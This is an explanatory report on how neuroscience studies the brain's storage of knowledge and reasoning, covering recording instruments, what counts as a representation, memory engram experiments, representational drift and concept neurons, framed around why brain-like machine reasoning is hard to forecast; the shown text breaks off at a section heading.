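# How the Brain Represents Knowledge and Reasons, and Why Brain-Like Machine Reasoning Is Hard to Date

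## What would have to be explained

Neuroscientists study knowledge and reasoning by recording brain cells while a person or an animal remembers, compares or plans, and by observing what goes wrong when some of those cells stop working. They have found cells that respond to one particular person, and they can sometimes tell from a recording what an animal is about to do. They cannot yet fully explain how a brain stores a fact, combines it with another and reaches a conclusion. Anyone who forecasts when a machine will reason as a brain does is therefore predicting when it will match a process that scientists have only partly described.

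### Neurons and the instruments that record them

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A spike travels down the neuron's outgoing fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and makes each receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire a spike. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with experience.

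A single neuron's firing is usually ambiguous. For example, a neuron in V1, the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes, might fire most for a vertical edge. A moderate number of spikes could then come from a faint vertical edge or from a sharp edge that leans a little. Reading many neurons with different preferred angles removes the ambiguity. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes work that recovered the angle from a population of V1 neurons regardless of contrast, even though contrast changed how individual neurons responded. Information that many neurons carry jointly in this way is called a population code.

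An electrode in the brain detects spikes from nearby cells and records their timing to less than a millisecond. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, used two of the newest probes to record about 1,100 neurons at once in a mouse, out of the tens of millions in its brain. Software then infers which cell fired each spike from the spike's shape, and it makes mistakes. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, surveyed 279 brain areas in 139 mice. Their software sorted the spikes into 621,733 units, of which only 75,708 passed the checks for being single, well-isolated neurons.

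Calcium imaging detects firing indirectly. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so experimenters give the neurons a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, and film the glow through a microscope. They can film tens of thousands of cells and find the same ones again days later, but mostly within a millimetre of the brain's surface and at 1 to 30 frames a second, and most single spikes do not show up. The choice of instrument affects the conclusions. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) compared electrode recordings with calcium imaging in mice that had watched the same images. Electrode recordings showed a larger share of responsive neurons, while imaging made the responsive neurons look more selective. Part of the gap came from the instruments, since electrodes tend to miss cells that rarely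 fire and the calcium signal exaggerates bursts of spikes. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found similar discrepancies in matched populations, including in how well information could be read out of the whole population.

Surgeons put electrodes into people only for medical reasons, so most studies of healthy people thinking rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner covers the whole brain, divided into small cubes of tissue called voxels, and measures the oxygen in the blood. Researchers usually take a rise in this signal to mean that neurons are more active, because active neurons use more oxygen and the blood supply increases by more than they need, leaving the blood richer in oxygen. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism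 across the human cortex*, checked this interpretation in 40 volunteers by estimating oxygen use separately. In regions where the signal rose during mental arithmetic, blood flow went up by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%, much as expected. But in about 40% of the voxels with a significant change in signal, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. If blood flow rises too little to meet the extra demand, the signal falls even though the tissue is working harder. The estimates of oxygen use also depend on a model, and over whole regions the mismatch occurred mainly where the signal fell. Even so, a fall in the signal is poor evidence that the neurons there have become less active.

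### What counts as a representation

All of these instruments reveal patterns of activity that correlate with things in the world, but a representation is more than a correlation. From here on, activity counts as a representation of a thing if it carries information about the thing, if later stages of the brain's processing use that information, and if it can be wrong.

The first condition has an exact form. Pohl and colleagues imagine a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Write *s* for the ripeness of the apple, *r* for the neural response, *H(s)* for the uncertainty about ripeness before anyone looks at the brain, and *H(s|r)* for the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The sensitivity of the response to ripeness is then

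(*H(s)* − *H(s|r)*) / *H(s)*,

which runs from 0 to 1. If half the apples are ripe, the starting uncertainty is one bit, and a response that leaves 0.2 bits has a sensitivity of 0.8. In practice researchers estimate this by decoding: they fit a statistical model that predicts *s* from *r* and test it on new trials. A decoder that beats chance shows that the information is there. A decoder that fails shows rather little, because a better one might have succeeded. There is also a trap in the choice of apples. If all the ripe ones are red, a response to redness will pass for a response to ripeness until somebody tries a variety that stays green.

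One thing can easily carry information about another. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that if representing something only meant carrying information about it, a person's heart rate would represent her excitement. They also distinguish information that is present from information in a usable format. For instance, the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but they need much more processing before the object's identity is easy to read off.

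*What does it mean to represent?* (2022) illustrates how a representation can be wrong with a piece of rope that triggers someone's representation of a snake. A case from Baker and colleagues shows why the possibility of error matters. A person puts on prism glasses that flip the image, and reaches to the left for an object on her right. The activity in her visual system still carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so the amount of information cannot explain the mistake. An explanation has to include how the rest of her brain uses the activity, in this case to steer her hand to the left, because a representation can be wrong only if it is used for something.

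Plenty of neuroscientists use the word "representation" more loosely. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) analysed survey answers from 520 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, a very large majority of whom said that cognition involves representations. The survey also described a typical experiment, in which part of the brain responds to pictures of faces, and asked whether the activity represents the faces. Neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed. They were much more willing to say that the brain responds to faces or processes them, and they were unwilling to say that a face area misrepresents anything when it responds to a house. Favela and Machery conclude that these scientists do not distinguish representations from natural signs. A representation, such as a map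 of a city, can be inaccurate, but a natural sign, such as smoke from a fire, cannot.

Respondents who learned that the area belonged to a wider network for recognising faces were no more willing to use the word, so sensible caution about thin, correlational evidence doesn't quite explain the hesitation. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, objects that its conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts, and Pohl and colleagues think that neuroscientists agree implicitly on what evidence counts. Baker and colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, concede that even they may not share a single definition.

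Middlebrooks (2025) moderated a podcast discussion among five of the disputants, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* The neuroscientist John Krakauer wants to keep the word for the rich mental capacities that Alzheimer's disease destroys. He thinks that applying it to information in neurons creates a false impression that someone has explained those capacities. The philosopher Frances Egan regards talk of representation as a practical gloss that picks out the part of a tangled causal process that matters for the ability under study. Rosa Cao would let each subfield keep its own usage, provided nobody shifts from one to another. Favela would drop the word altogether, while Machery suspects that its vagueness helps specialists talk to each other. Krakauer and Cao both worry about confusing one meaning with another, and this report prefers the strict definition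 for the same reason. Under the loose one, people can too easily mistake a finding that information is present for an explanation of thought.

### Why decoding does not establish use

Suppose an experimenter can predict an animal's choice from the activity in some brain area. That area may drive the choice. But another area may drive it and send a signal back, or some outside factor, such as a recent reward, may influence both the activity and the choice.

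Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, found a way to tell some of these apart in four macaque monkeys. Two judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and two judged shapes, while electrodes recorded from a visual area suited to the task. The electrodes picked up spikes and the local field potential, which is made up of slower changes in voltage that reflect the combined activity of many cells, including input from elsewhere. The researchers then injected a drug that stopped the local neurons from spiking. Neurons that don't spike can't pass their information to the rest of the brain, so if part of the field potential still predicts the choice after the injection, that part does not produce the choice.

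Ripples of 70 to 150 cycles a second predicted the choice before the injection but not afterwards. Ripples of 30 to 70 cycles a second predicted it about equally well without the drug (0.526) and with it (0.521), where 0.5 is guessing. These effects are tiny. The drug also made the monkeys worse at the task, so the silenced areas do contribute to the judgement. But the slower ripples still carried information about the decision at a site that no longer had any spikes to influence it, which a decoder alone could not have revealed.

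The problem grows with the size of the recording. Meshulam and colleagues could decode a mouse's choice from activity in many brain areas just before it moved. Since the mice chose correctly about 81% of the time, the side they chose was usually the side where they had just seen the picture, and the decoding analysis did not separate the two.

To establish that the brain uses a neural signal, researchers have to intervene on it. Pohl and colleagues cite a classic 1990 experiment in which researchers electrically stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and monkeys then reported that direction more often. The effects of switching neurons off are harder to interpret. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced a parietal area in one half of the brain in four monkeys.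 The monkeys at first avoided choosing targets on the opposite side, but in most sessions the bias faded over a few hundred trials, even though the neurons stayed silent. Other neurons had presumably taken over. Earlier experiments that silenced a smaller volume of the same area had found little or no effect, but it would have been wrong to infer that the area plays no part.

### Knowledge, reasoning and levels of explanation

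Knowledge here means information that a brain has stored from one situation and can apply in others. Reasoning means combining pieces of information to reach a conclusion that none of them contains alone. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. If Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cat, then Ann is taller than Cat. In induction, the conclusion goes beyond the evidence and may be wrong. A commuter whose bus has been late twenty Mondays in a row expects it to be late next Monday, but it may come on time.

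*Solving new problems* (2026), a Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interview with the neuroscientist Saurabh Vyas, calls how neurons do either "a profound open question". Vyas compares the task he gives animals to multiplying 719 by 41, where hardly anyone has memorised the answer but many people know the steps. He teaches an animal the rules of two kinds of puzzle, then shows it a puzzle, hides it, and makes the animal wait before answering by touching a series of spots. He can use activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to follow three separate decisions, which the animal makes in varying order, and to predict its answer before it responds. This is about as close as anyone has come to watching an animal work something out, but it is still decoding and has the limits just described.

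The vision neuroscientist David Marr argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that one can explain an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the method it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the method. The inference about Ann shows how different these levels are.

At the level of the problem, the explanation is that "taller than" is transitive. If Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cat, then Ann is taller than Cat, even if nobody has compared the two. The explanation also covers cases without an answer, since if we know only that Ann and Cat are both taller than Bea, we can't infer which of them is taller.

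There are at least two candidate methods. A brain might hold the two statements separately, notice that Bea appears in both, and apply a rule. Or it might place all three people on an imagined line and read the answer off their positions. Both methods reach the same conclusion, but they should produce different behaviour with a longer list of names. Linking statements should take longer the more links there are, whereas people far apart on a line should be the easiest to compare.

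At the level of machinery, researchers would have to identify which neurons stand for Ann, Bea and Cat, and what keeps the order in place, whether changes in synapses or continuing activity. They would also have to explain binding, the linking of an item to its role, because Bea is the shorter person in one statement and the taller in the other, and the brain must not mix the two up. Then they would have to show how all this leads to the answer "Ann". Nobody can do this yet for a human brain. Even complete data about the machinery might not reveal the method the brain uses.

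### Three meanings of "brain-like"

Forecasts of brain-like machine reasoning are ambiguous when they do not specify the kind of likeness. A machine may match the brain's performance, answering some range of problems as well as a person does. It may use the brain's method. Or it may be a physical copy, which reproduces a particular brain's causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. A few lines of code can answer the question about Ann and Cat as well as a person can, but this is no evidence that the code uses the person's method. A faithful copy would share both the brain's method and its performance, possibly without anyone understanding how it worked.

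Some of these goals are therefore easier to date than others. A forecaster can try to date performance by choosing a test and following the scores, or by estimating how much computing power a machine would need. One can track progress toward a copy by counting the neurons that researchers have mapped, but the count does not show how much detail about each neuron the copy must include. Forecasters have hardly anything to extrapolate for method, because the method has not been identified and progress toward it cannot be measured.

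For every experiment and forecast in this field, we can ask what the researchers found, what the finding leaves unexplained, and what it implies about when a machine will reason like a brain, and in which of these meanings.

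## The search for the physical trace of a memory

People can recall a childhood address they have not thought about for years, so some physical trace of it must persist while the neurons involved are doing other things. Richard Semon, a German zoologist, named this lasting trace the engram in the early twentieth century. Neuroscientists can now label some of the cells in a mouse's engram and make the mouse act as though it remembers by switching those cells on. They cannot yet tell what the mouse remembers by examining the cells.

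### The standard account

The dominant view, that synapses store memories, goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb. In 1949 he proposed that a memory resides in a cell assembly, a group of neurons whose connections have strengthened because the neurons were active together. Suppose someone eats lemon ice cream beside a harbour that smells of diesel. Some neurons respond to the taste and others to the smell, and wherever a neuron in one group helps make a neuron in the other fire, the synapse between them gets stronger. Years later a whiff of diesel activates part of the assembly, the strengthened synapses pass the activity to the rest, and the person remembers the ice cream.

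In 1973, Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo published evidence of a process that could do this. They sent rapid bursts of electrical pulses into a pathway in the rabbit hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is essential for forming memories of events. Afterwards, single pulses produced a larger response than before. This effect, called long-term potentiation (LTP), can last at least a year.

In the best-studied form, the sending neuron releases the chemical glutamate, which acts on two kinds of receptor in the receiving neuron. AMPA receptors open immediately and push the receiving neuron toward firing. NMDA receptors stay blocked unless the receiving neuron is already strongly active, so they open only when both neurons are active, which is Hebb's condition. Calcium then flows in and starts a chain of reactions that adds AMPA receptors to the synapse, so the next spike to arrive has a larger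 effect. A different pattern of calcium weakens the synapse, which is called long-term depression. Only the synapses that received glutamate change, so a neuron with thousands of synapses can take part in many memories.

Long-term potentiation (LTP) fades within hours unless the neuron makes new proteins. The neuron can make some of them beside the synapse, far from the cell body. Four members of the Society for Neuroscience won the Kavli Prize for discovering this local production (SfN, 2026). For LTP to last weeks, the neuron must also switch on genes.

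Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, assess the synaptic account against four predictions. Learning should change the strength of synapses, and in many brain areas it does. Preventing the change should prevent learning, and most of the evidence is of this kind. Undoing the change should erase the memory, and a smaller number of experiments have achieved this. Making the same changes in an animal that never had the experience should give it the memory, but Abraham and colleagues found very little evidence that anyone can do this. To create any chosen memory this way, an experimenter would have to know which pattern of synaptic strengths represents it.

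### Switching a memory on and off

Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, got around this problem by labelling the neurons that were active while a mouse formed a memory. They engineered mice in which highly active neurons in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, made a protein that caused them to fire under blue light. A drug in the food blocked the labelling, so the experimenters could choose when it happened by removing the drug.

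The mice first spent time in chamber A, where they rarely froze in fear, whether the light was on or off. The experimenters then withdrew the drug, gave the mice foot shocks in a different chamber, B, and put the drug back. When they returned the mice to chamber A and turned on the light, the mice froze, although they had never been shocked there.

They froze about 15% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for mice returned to a chamber where they had been shocked. The method explained part of this gap. Freezing rose to about 25% with a shorter drug-free period, which labelled fewer irrelevant cells, and reached about 35% with light in both halves of the brain. Mice that had visited chamber B without shocks had as many labelled cells but did not freeze in the light. Mice whose labelled cells came from a harmless third chamber did not freeze either, even though they too had learned to fear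 chamber B. The light therefore had to stimulate the cells that were active during the frightening experience.

A year later the same laboratory created a memory of something that had not happened. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, labelled the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless chamber, then switched those cells on while giving the mice shocks somewhere else. The mice froze when they were returned to the harmless chamber. They showed little fear in a new chamber, so they had not become more fearful in general. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, report that the method failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where exploring a chamber labels 40 to 70% of the neurons instead of a few per cent. They suspect that making so many cells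 fire at once destroys the precise timing that CA1 relies on.

Other researchers have erased memories. Some killed or silenced the neurons that a fear memory had recruited in the amygdala, a region central to fear, and the mice no longer recalled it. Later experiments, which Abraham and colleagues review, altered synapses. In one, rats learned to fear the stimulation of a pathway into the amygdala. Weakening the pathway's synapses with long-term depression abolished the fear, and strengthening them with LTP restored it. The memory might still have been stored elsewhere, with the weakened pathway merely failing to reach it. A further experiment is harder to explain that way. Two fear memories shared many amygdala neurons, and weakening the synapses that belonged to one memory removed it and left the other intact. If whole neurons had stored the memories, this should have impaired both.

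These results go well beyond decoding because the labelled cells pass the strict test for a representation. The mouse's brain uses their activity and can be wrong in doing so, as it is when the mouse fears a harmless chamber. But Liu and colleagues cautioned that the dentate cells are sufficient to trigger the behaviour and may not be necessary, since other parts of the hippocampus could hold their own record of the chamber. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists a later experiment in which silencing such cells during recall reduced the fear, so they normally contribute. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* raises the possibility that they do so by activating amygdala cells that hold the link between chamber and shock. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* locates parts of one memory in many regions.

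None of the experiments shows how the brain encodes what happened. The researchers selected cells by when they had been active, and they didn't need to know what any cell represented because the mouse's own brain interpreted the activity. Freezing is also weak evidence of what the mouse recalls, since it might remember the floor and smell of chamber B or only feel afraid. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* treats it as an open question whether artificial activation retrieves the same content as natural recall.

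### Storage somewhere other than synaptic strength

One result from the same line of work counts against the simplest version of the standard account. In *What is memory?* (Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues, 2016), Pignatelli, Ryan and Tonegawa describe mice that received a drug blocking protein production just after training. The labelled cells lost the extra synaptic strength that learning had given them, and the mice showed no sign of remembering. But when the researchers activated the labelled cells with light, the mice froze as much as undrugged mice did. Labelled cells in the dentate gyrus had also kept their preferential connections to labelled cells in the next part of the hippocampus. The three infer that the memory lies in which cells connect to which, and that synaptic strength determines whether an ordinary cue can retrieve it.

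An animal that forgets naturally has not necessarily lost the memory either. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, mice learned to fear a chamber at 17 days old and later forgot it. They froze again at 63 days old when light activated the labelled cells.

It is less clear whether engram cells preferentially connect to each other. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, used electron microscopes to reconstruct the connections of neurons that had been active during learning. These neurons had expanded their connections whether or not the cells they connected to had also been active. This finding fits poorly with the wiring hypothesis and with Hebb's theory.

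A different candidate is excitability, how easily a neuron fires in response to input. A neuron can change its excitability by altering the channels in its outer membrane. Excitability probably helps determine which neurons join an engram, but it is a crude way to store content because changing it affects the neuron's response to all its inputs. It could not easily explain how researchers erased one of two memories that shared the same neurons.

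Memory may also depend on changes inside the cell. In their contribution to *What is memory?*, Andrii Rudenko and Li-Huei Tsai propose that learning leaves chemical marks on a neuron's DNA and on the proteins that package it, and that these marks prime certain genes. Recall would then switch those genes on, and the neuron would modify its synapses. The nucleus would therefore help preserve the memory, while synapses would still express it. *Off the beaten track* (Smythies, 2015) collects more radical hypotheses for others to test, including storage in the cell's internal scaffolding and in "bar codes" made of receptor molecules.

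A surprising experiment in favour of molecular storage used sea slugs. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization in Untrained Aplysia*, Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave slugs electric shocks until they withdrew from a touch for longer than usual. They then extracted RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genetic instructions, and injected it into unshocked slugs, which also began to withdraw for longer. But the recipients acquired a general jumpiness, which a molecule that makes neurons more reactive could produce without carrying any record of what happened. Nobody has transferred knowledge of a particular place or fact this way. Abraham and colleagues, one of whom led the slug experiment, wrote that there is little evidence that non-synaptic changes can store long-term memories by themselves, especially in mammals.

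### Gallistel's objection

The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that synaptic strength is unsuited to storing facts. *Memory and the Computational Brain* (Gallistel and King, 2009) starts with evidence of what animals know. A desert ant wanders in search of food, then runs straight back toward its nest. If an experimenter moves it before the return trip, it runs the same distance and direction as it would have from its original position, and misses the nest by the amount it was moved. It must have kept a running total of its movements. Scrub jays that hide worms and peanuts remember where each item is and roughly how long ago they hid it, and they stop looking for the worms once the worms have had time to rot. These animals appear to store quantities that they can later retrieve and combine.

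Now take a common rule for how a synapse strengthens. Let *w* be its strength, between 0 and 1, and let each learning trial close a fraction *α* of the gap that remains, so that after *n* trials

*w* = 1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*.

The fraction *α* is larger when, for instance, the shock is stronger or follows the warning sound more closely. One trial with *α* = 0.75 leaves a strength of 0.75, and so do two trials with *α* = 0.5. One therefore can't tell from the final strength how many trials there were, how strong the shock was or how long the delay lasted. Gallistel concludes that the brain needs a memory more like a computer's, from which it can read a number back. He suggests that molecules inside the neuron, perhaps chains like RNA, store these numbers.

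His best evidence comes from a ferret experiment described in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues, 2014). The researchers stimulated the input fibres of single neurons in the cerebellum, then after a fixed delay delivered a second signal of the kind normally triggered by something unpleasant. The neurons learned to pause their firing at about the right moment. The input carried no information about the passage of time, and a drug blocked inhibition from neighbouring cells, so the timing seemed to come from within the neuron. Hayworth, who favours the synaptic account, lists this result as a possible exception to it in *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize* (2019).

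The usual reply is that no single synapse has to store the number. Suppose different neurons become active one, two and three seconds after a sound, and a shock at two seconds strengthens only the synapses of those active then. The synapses together store the delay as a population code, because it can be recovered from which of them changed. An ant could likewise keep its running total in continuing neural activity during a trip, without storing anything permanently. This reply refutes the claim that synapses cannot store quantities, but it doesn't explain the ferret neurons, which received no such sequence of inputs. Still, a timer inside one specialised type of cell is much more limited than a general molecular memory, and nobody has found the molecular code or the machinery that would write and read it.

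### Stable memories and drifting activity

The neurons active during recall can also change over time. This is puzzling because, on the standard account, a memory that stays the same should keep activating much the same neurons. Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, filmed thousands of neurons in mice that explored a familiar place for weeks. Many of these neurons fire only when the mouse is at a particular spot. On any two days, only about 15 to 25% of the active cells were the same, although those cells kept their preferred spots. Neuroscientists call this gradual turnover representational drift.

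Representational drift also appears in electrode recordings, so it isn't just an artefact of calcium imaging. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, trained a decoder to identify odours from neural activity in mice. After 32 days, the decoder did little better than chance. Pairing an odour with shocks did not stabilise the neural response to it.

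Later stages of processing may rely on whatever stays constant. The 15 to 25% of cells that Ziv and colleagues found in common were enough to work out the mouse's position. Alternatively, the neurons that receive the drifting signal may keep adjusting their synapses to follow it. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, tested both ideas on recordings from mice running a maze they had learned. The drift was more orderly than expected by chance, which helped a fixed decoder, but its performance still declined over time. They calculated that a modest and biologically realistic amount of synaptic change could compensate. Hayworth points to a related proposal for synapses, in which the members of a cell assembly keep reinforcing one another, so the group preserves the memory while individual synapses appear and disappear.

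Some apparent drift may also come from changes in what the animal is doing or learning. Kim, Daie and Li (2025), in *A combinatorial neural code for long-term motor memory*, followed neurons in the motor cortex of mice for up to six months and found little drift while the task stayed the same. When the mice learned a new task that needed the same movements, a new pattern of activity appeared alongside the old one, and the old pattern returned when the mice went back to the old task. So drift varies between brain areas, and none of these explanations has to cover every case.

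### A prize for reading a memory from a dead brain

Aspirational Neuroscience, a group founded by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, offers $100,000 to the first team to "decode a 'non-trivial' memory from a static map of synaptic connectivity". Zeleznikow-Johnston, in *The Memory Decoding Challenge*, gives two examples that would qualify. A team could examine a zebra finch's preserved brain and work out which song the bird had learned, or examine a rat's and work out its route through a maze. Inferring a history of exercise from enlarged muscles would be too trivial. Hayworth also leads the Brain Preservation Foundation, which hopes that future scientists will revive people from preserved brains, but the test is useful even to people who find that idea absurd.

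Reading a memory from a map of a preserved brain would require researchers to know how the memory is encoded. The engram experiments don't require this, because the living mouse interprets the engram for them. A preserved brain also has no activity, so the task differs from decoding live activity, which *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep* (2025) attempts with a model trained on spikes from people watching an audiovisual episode. Success would show that synapses hold enough information to specify at least one learned memory, and would undercut the claim that such content must lie in molecules or in continuing activity. Failure would be much less decisive, because the information might be in the map without anyone knowing how to read it. Hayworth would respond to failure by adding the locations of important molecules to the maps. The result would indicate how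 much detail a scan has to capture to make a physical copy of a brain, which neuroscientists disagree about.

Nobody had won the prize by December 2025, when Brain Inspired released a panel discussion about it, *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025). The group offering the prize also gives $25,000 awards for steps toward it, and INB's *Institute Research Recognized at Society for Neuroscience 2025* (2025) lists Sebastian Seung, Srinivas Turaga and Sven Dorkenwald as that year's recipients.

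Several panellists thought birdsong was the easiest target because there is a definite theory of how the brain produces it. According to the theory, a chain of neurons in a region called HVC fires in a timed sequence, and each link triggers a particular sound through its connections to a motor area. If the theory is right, a team could trace the chain and reconstruct the song. Michał Januszewski of Google imagined software that turns a brain scan into an audio file, but another panellist guessed that the chain doesn't exist.

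A mouse's memory of a maze is harder to find. Helene Schmidt, who maps the hippocampus, said there are many models of how a mouse stores a route, but researchers do not know exactly which connections to examine. Some participants doubted that anyone could interpret a mammal's wiring without first recording what its neurons respond to while it is alive. People also still have to check and correct the maps by hand, and because so few brains have been mapped, researchers can't easily tell a difference due to learning from ordinary variation between individuals.

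The panellists guessed that someone would win in two to five years, while Middlebrooks, who chaired the discussion, guessed more than 30. The guesses differ partly because "non-trivial" can cover very different memories. The shorter estimates fit a bird's song stored in a small, well-studied circuit, but one audience member thought that an episode a person can remember and describe might take closer to 30 years. Reading a song would also not show how a brain stores a fact such as "Ann is taller than Bea", for which there is no comparable theory of where to look.

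## Concept neurons in the human temporal lobe

The engram experiments select cells by when they were active, so researchers can't tell from them what any one cell represents. In people, researchers can instead show a patient a hundred pictures and see which pictures make a particular cell fire. Some cells in the human temporal lobe fire in response to one particular person, whether the patient sees that person's photograph or reads their name.

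### Electrodes in epilepsy patients

When drugs do not control a person's epilepsy, surgeons may be able to remove the tissue where the seizures start. To find it, they implant thin electrodes deep in the brain and wait for seizures. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers use this wait to record single neurons through fine wires. The 25 patients in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (Reber, Bausch and colleagues, 2019) stayed in hospital for seven to ten days and had about 70 wires each, with one or two units per wire. The wires ended in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, the amygdala and the neighbouring entorhinal and parahippocampal cortex. Medical need determines where the electrodes go, and all the evidence comes from people with epilepsy.

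One early cell became known as the Jennifer Aniston neuron because it fired for different pictures of the actress. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it did not fire when she stood next to Brad Pitt, but it did fire for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* collects other early cases. A neuron in the hippocampus fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her written name, and pictures of her masked as Catwoman. A photograph and a written name look almost nothing alike, so these cells, which neuroscientists call concept neurons, respond to who the person is.

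Concept neurons are a minority even among selective cells. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), Niediek, Reber and colleagues recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients, showing each patient up to a dozen pictures that had already produced responses. They found 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these also responded to the matching written name.

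### Why one picture in a hundred is not one grandmother

In the 1960s the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin came up with the idea of a "grandmother cell", a cell that responds to the sight of one's grandmother. In the strict version, the cell fires only for her, and no other cell does the same. Arithmetic makes it unlikely that even a neuron that responds to only one picture in a hundred is a cell of this kind.

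Suppose a person can recognise 10,000 people and things. A neuron that responds to 1% of them responds to 100, and a random set of 100 pictures will include one of those on average. For a neuron that responds to only one item, the set has just a 1% chance of including that item. If every neuron were like this, about 1% of them would respond to at least one picture. When Reber and colleagues showed their patients 100 pictures, 785 of 4,917 units, or 16%, responded to at least one.

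If each unit responds to a fraction *f* of all the things a person knows, the chance that it responds to at least one of 100 random pictures is

1 − (1 − *f*)^100.

Setting this to 0.16 gives an *f* of about 0.0017, or 17 things out of 10,000. This estimate is rough because neurons differ, the pictures came in related groups, and only 41% of the units were clearly single neurons, so some of the others probably combined several cells. But it would have to be off by a factor of 17 for the strict version to be true.

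The evidence is even stronger against the other half of the strict version, that each item has a single cell. Depending on the category and the brain area, a picture produced responses in roughly 0.25 to 2% of units. In an area with ten million neurons, that would be 25,000 to 200,000 cells. If only one cell responded to Oprah Winfrey, a surgeon placing a few dozen wires would almost certainly miss it. The evidence fits sparse coding better, in which each item activates a small fraction of the neurons and each neuron responds to a small fraction of the items. *An extension of the localist representation theory* still counts concept neurons as grandmother cells, which requires a looser definition.

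### Categories and pronouns

The hundred pictures were split evenly among ten categories, such as birds, clothes and musical instruments. Patients saw every picture ten times and pressed a button to say whether it showed something natural or man-made. To compare pictures, Reber and colleagues treated the units' activity in response to each picture as a point in a space with one axis per unit. The arrangement of these points is called the representational geometry.

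Pictures from the same category produced similar patterns. In the amygdala, the patterns for fruit were also close to those for prepared food, and the patterns for wild animals were close to those for birds and insects. A decoder trained on half the pictures could classify the other half by category, and most errors in decoding individual pictures were confusions within a category. Four measures of visual similarity did not reproduce the grouping. In the hippocampus, the patterns also separated natural from man-made things, but this is less impressive because the patients were sorting the pictures in exactly this way.

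As a group, even the units that didn't meet the threshold for a response to any picture carried information about categories. One unit that responded to several items of clothing also fired slightly more for a denim jacket, but not enough to count as a response. A strict threshold therefore makes such a cell look more selective than it is. Reber and colleagues conclude that these neurons respond in degrees, most strongly to a few things and more weakly to things with related meanings.

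A concept neuron can also respond to a pronoun that refers to its concept. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024) first looked for cells that responded to particular people or characters, then had patients read sentence pairs such as "Shrek and Fiona went to a restaurant. He ordered a drink." They analyzed 307 units from 49 sessions and found that a cell that fired for "Shrek" fired again at "he" when the word referred to Shrek. The word looks the same whoever it refers to, so the cell's response depended on how the patient understood the sentence.

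PsyPost's *Concept cells and pronouns*, which includes an interview with Dijksterhuis, reports that the 22 patients were more likely to identify "he" correctly when the cell had responded strongly to the pronoun. Some sentences were ambiguous, such as one in which Donald Trump and Shrek walked into a bar and "he" sat at the table. When patients later chose Shrek, the Shrek cell had responded more strongly as they read his name, before they reached the pronoun. Closer attention to Shrek could explain both the response and the choice. The sentences were also easy, since gender alone settled all the unambiguous ones. And because the cell's firing indicates who "he" is but not whether he ordered the drink or served it, the binding problem remains.

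### Separate cells for content and context

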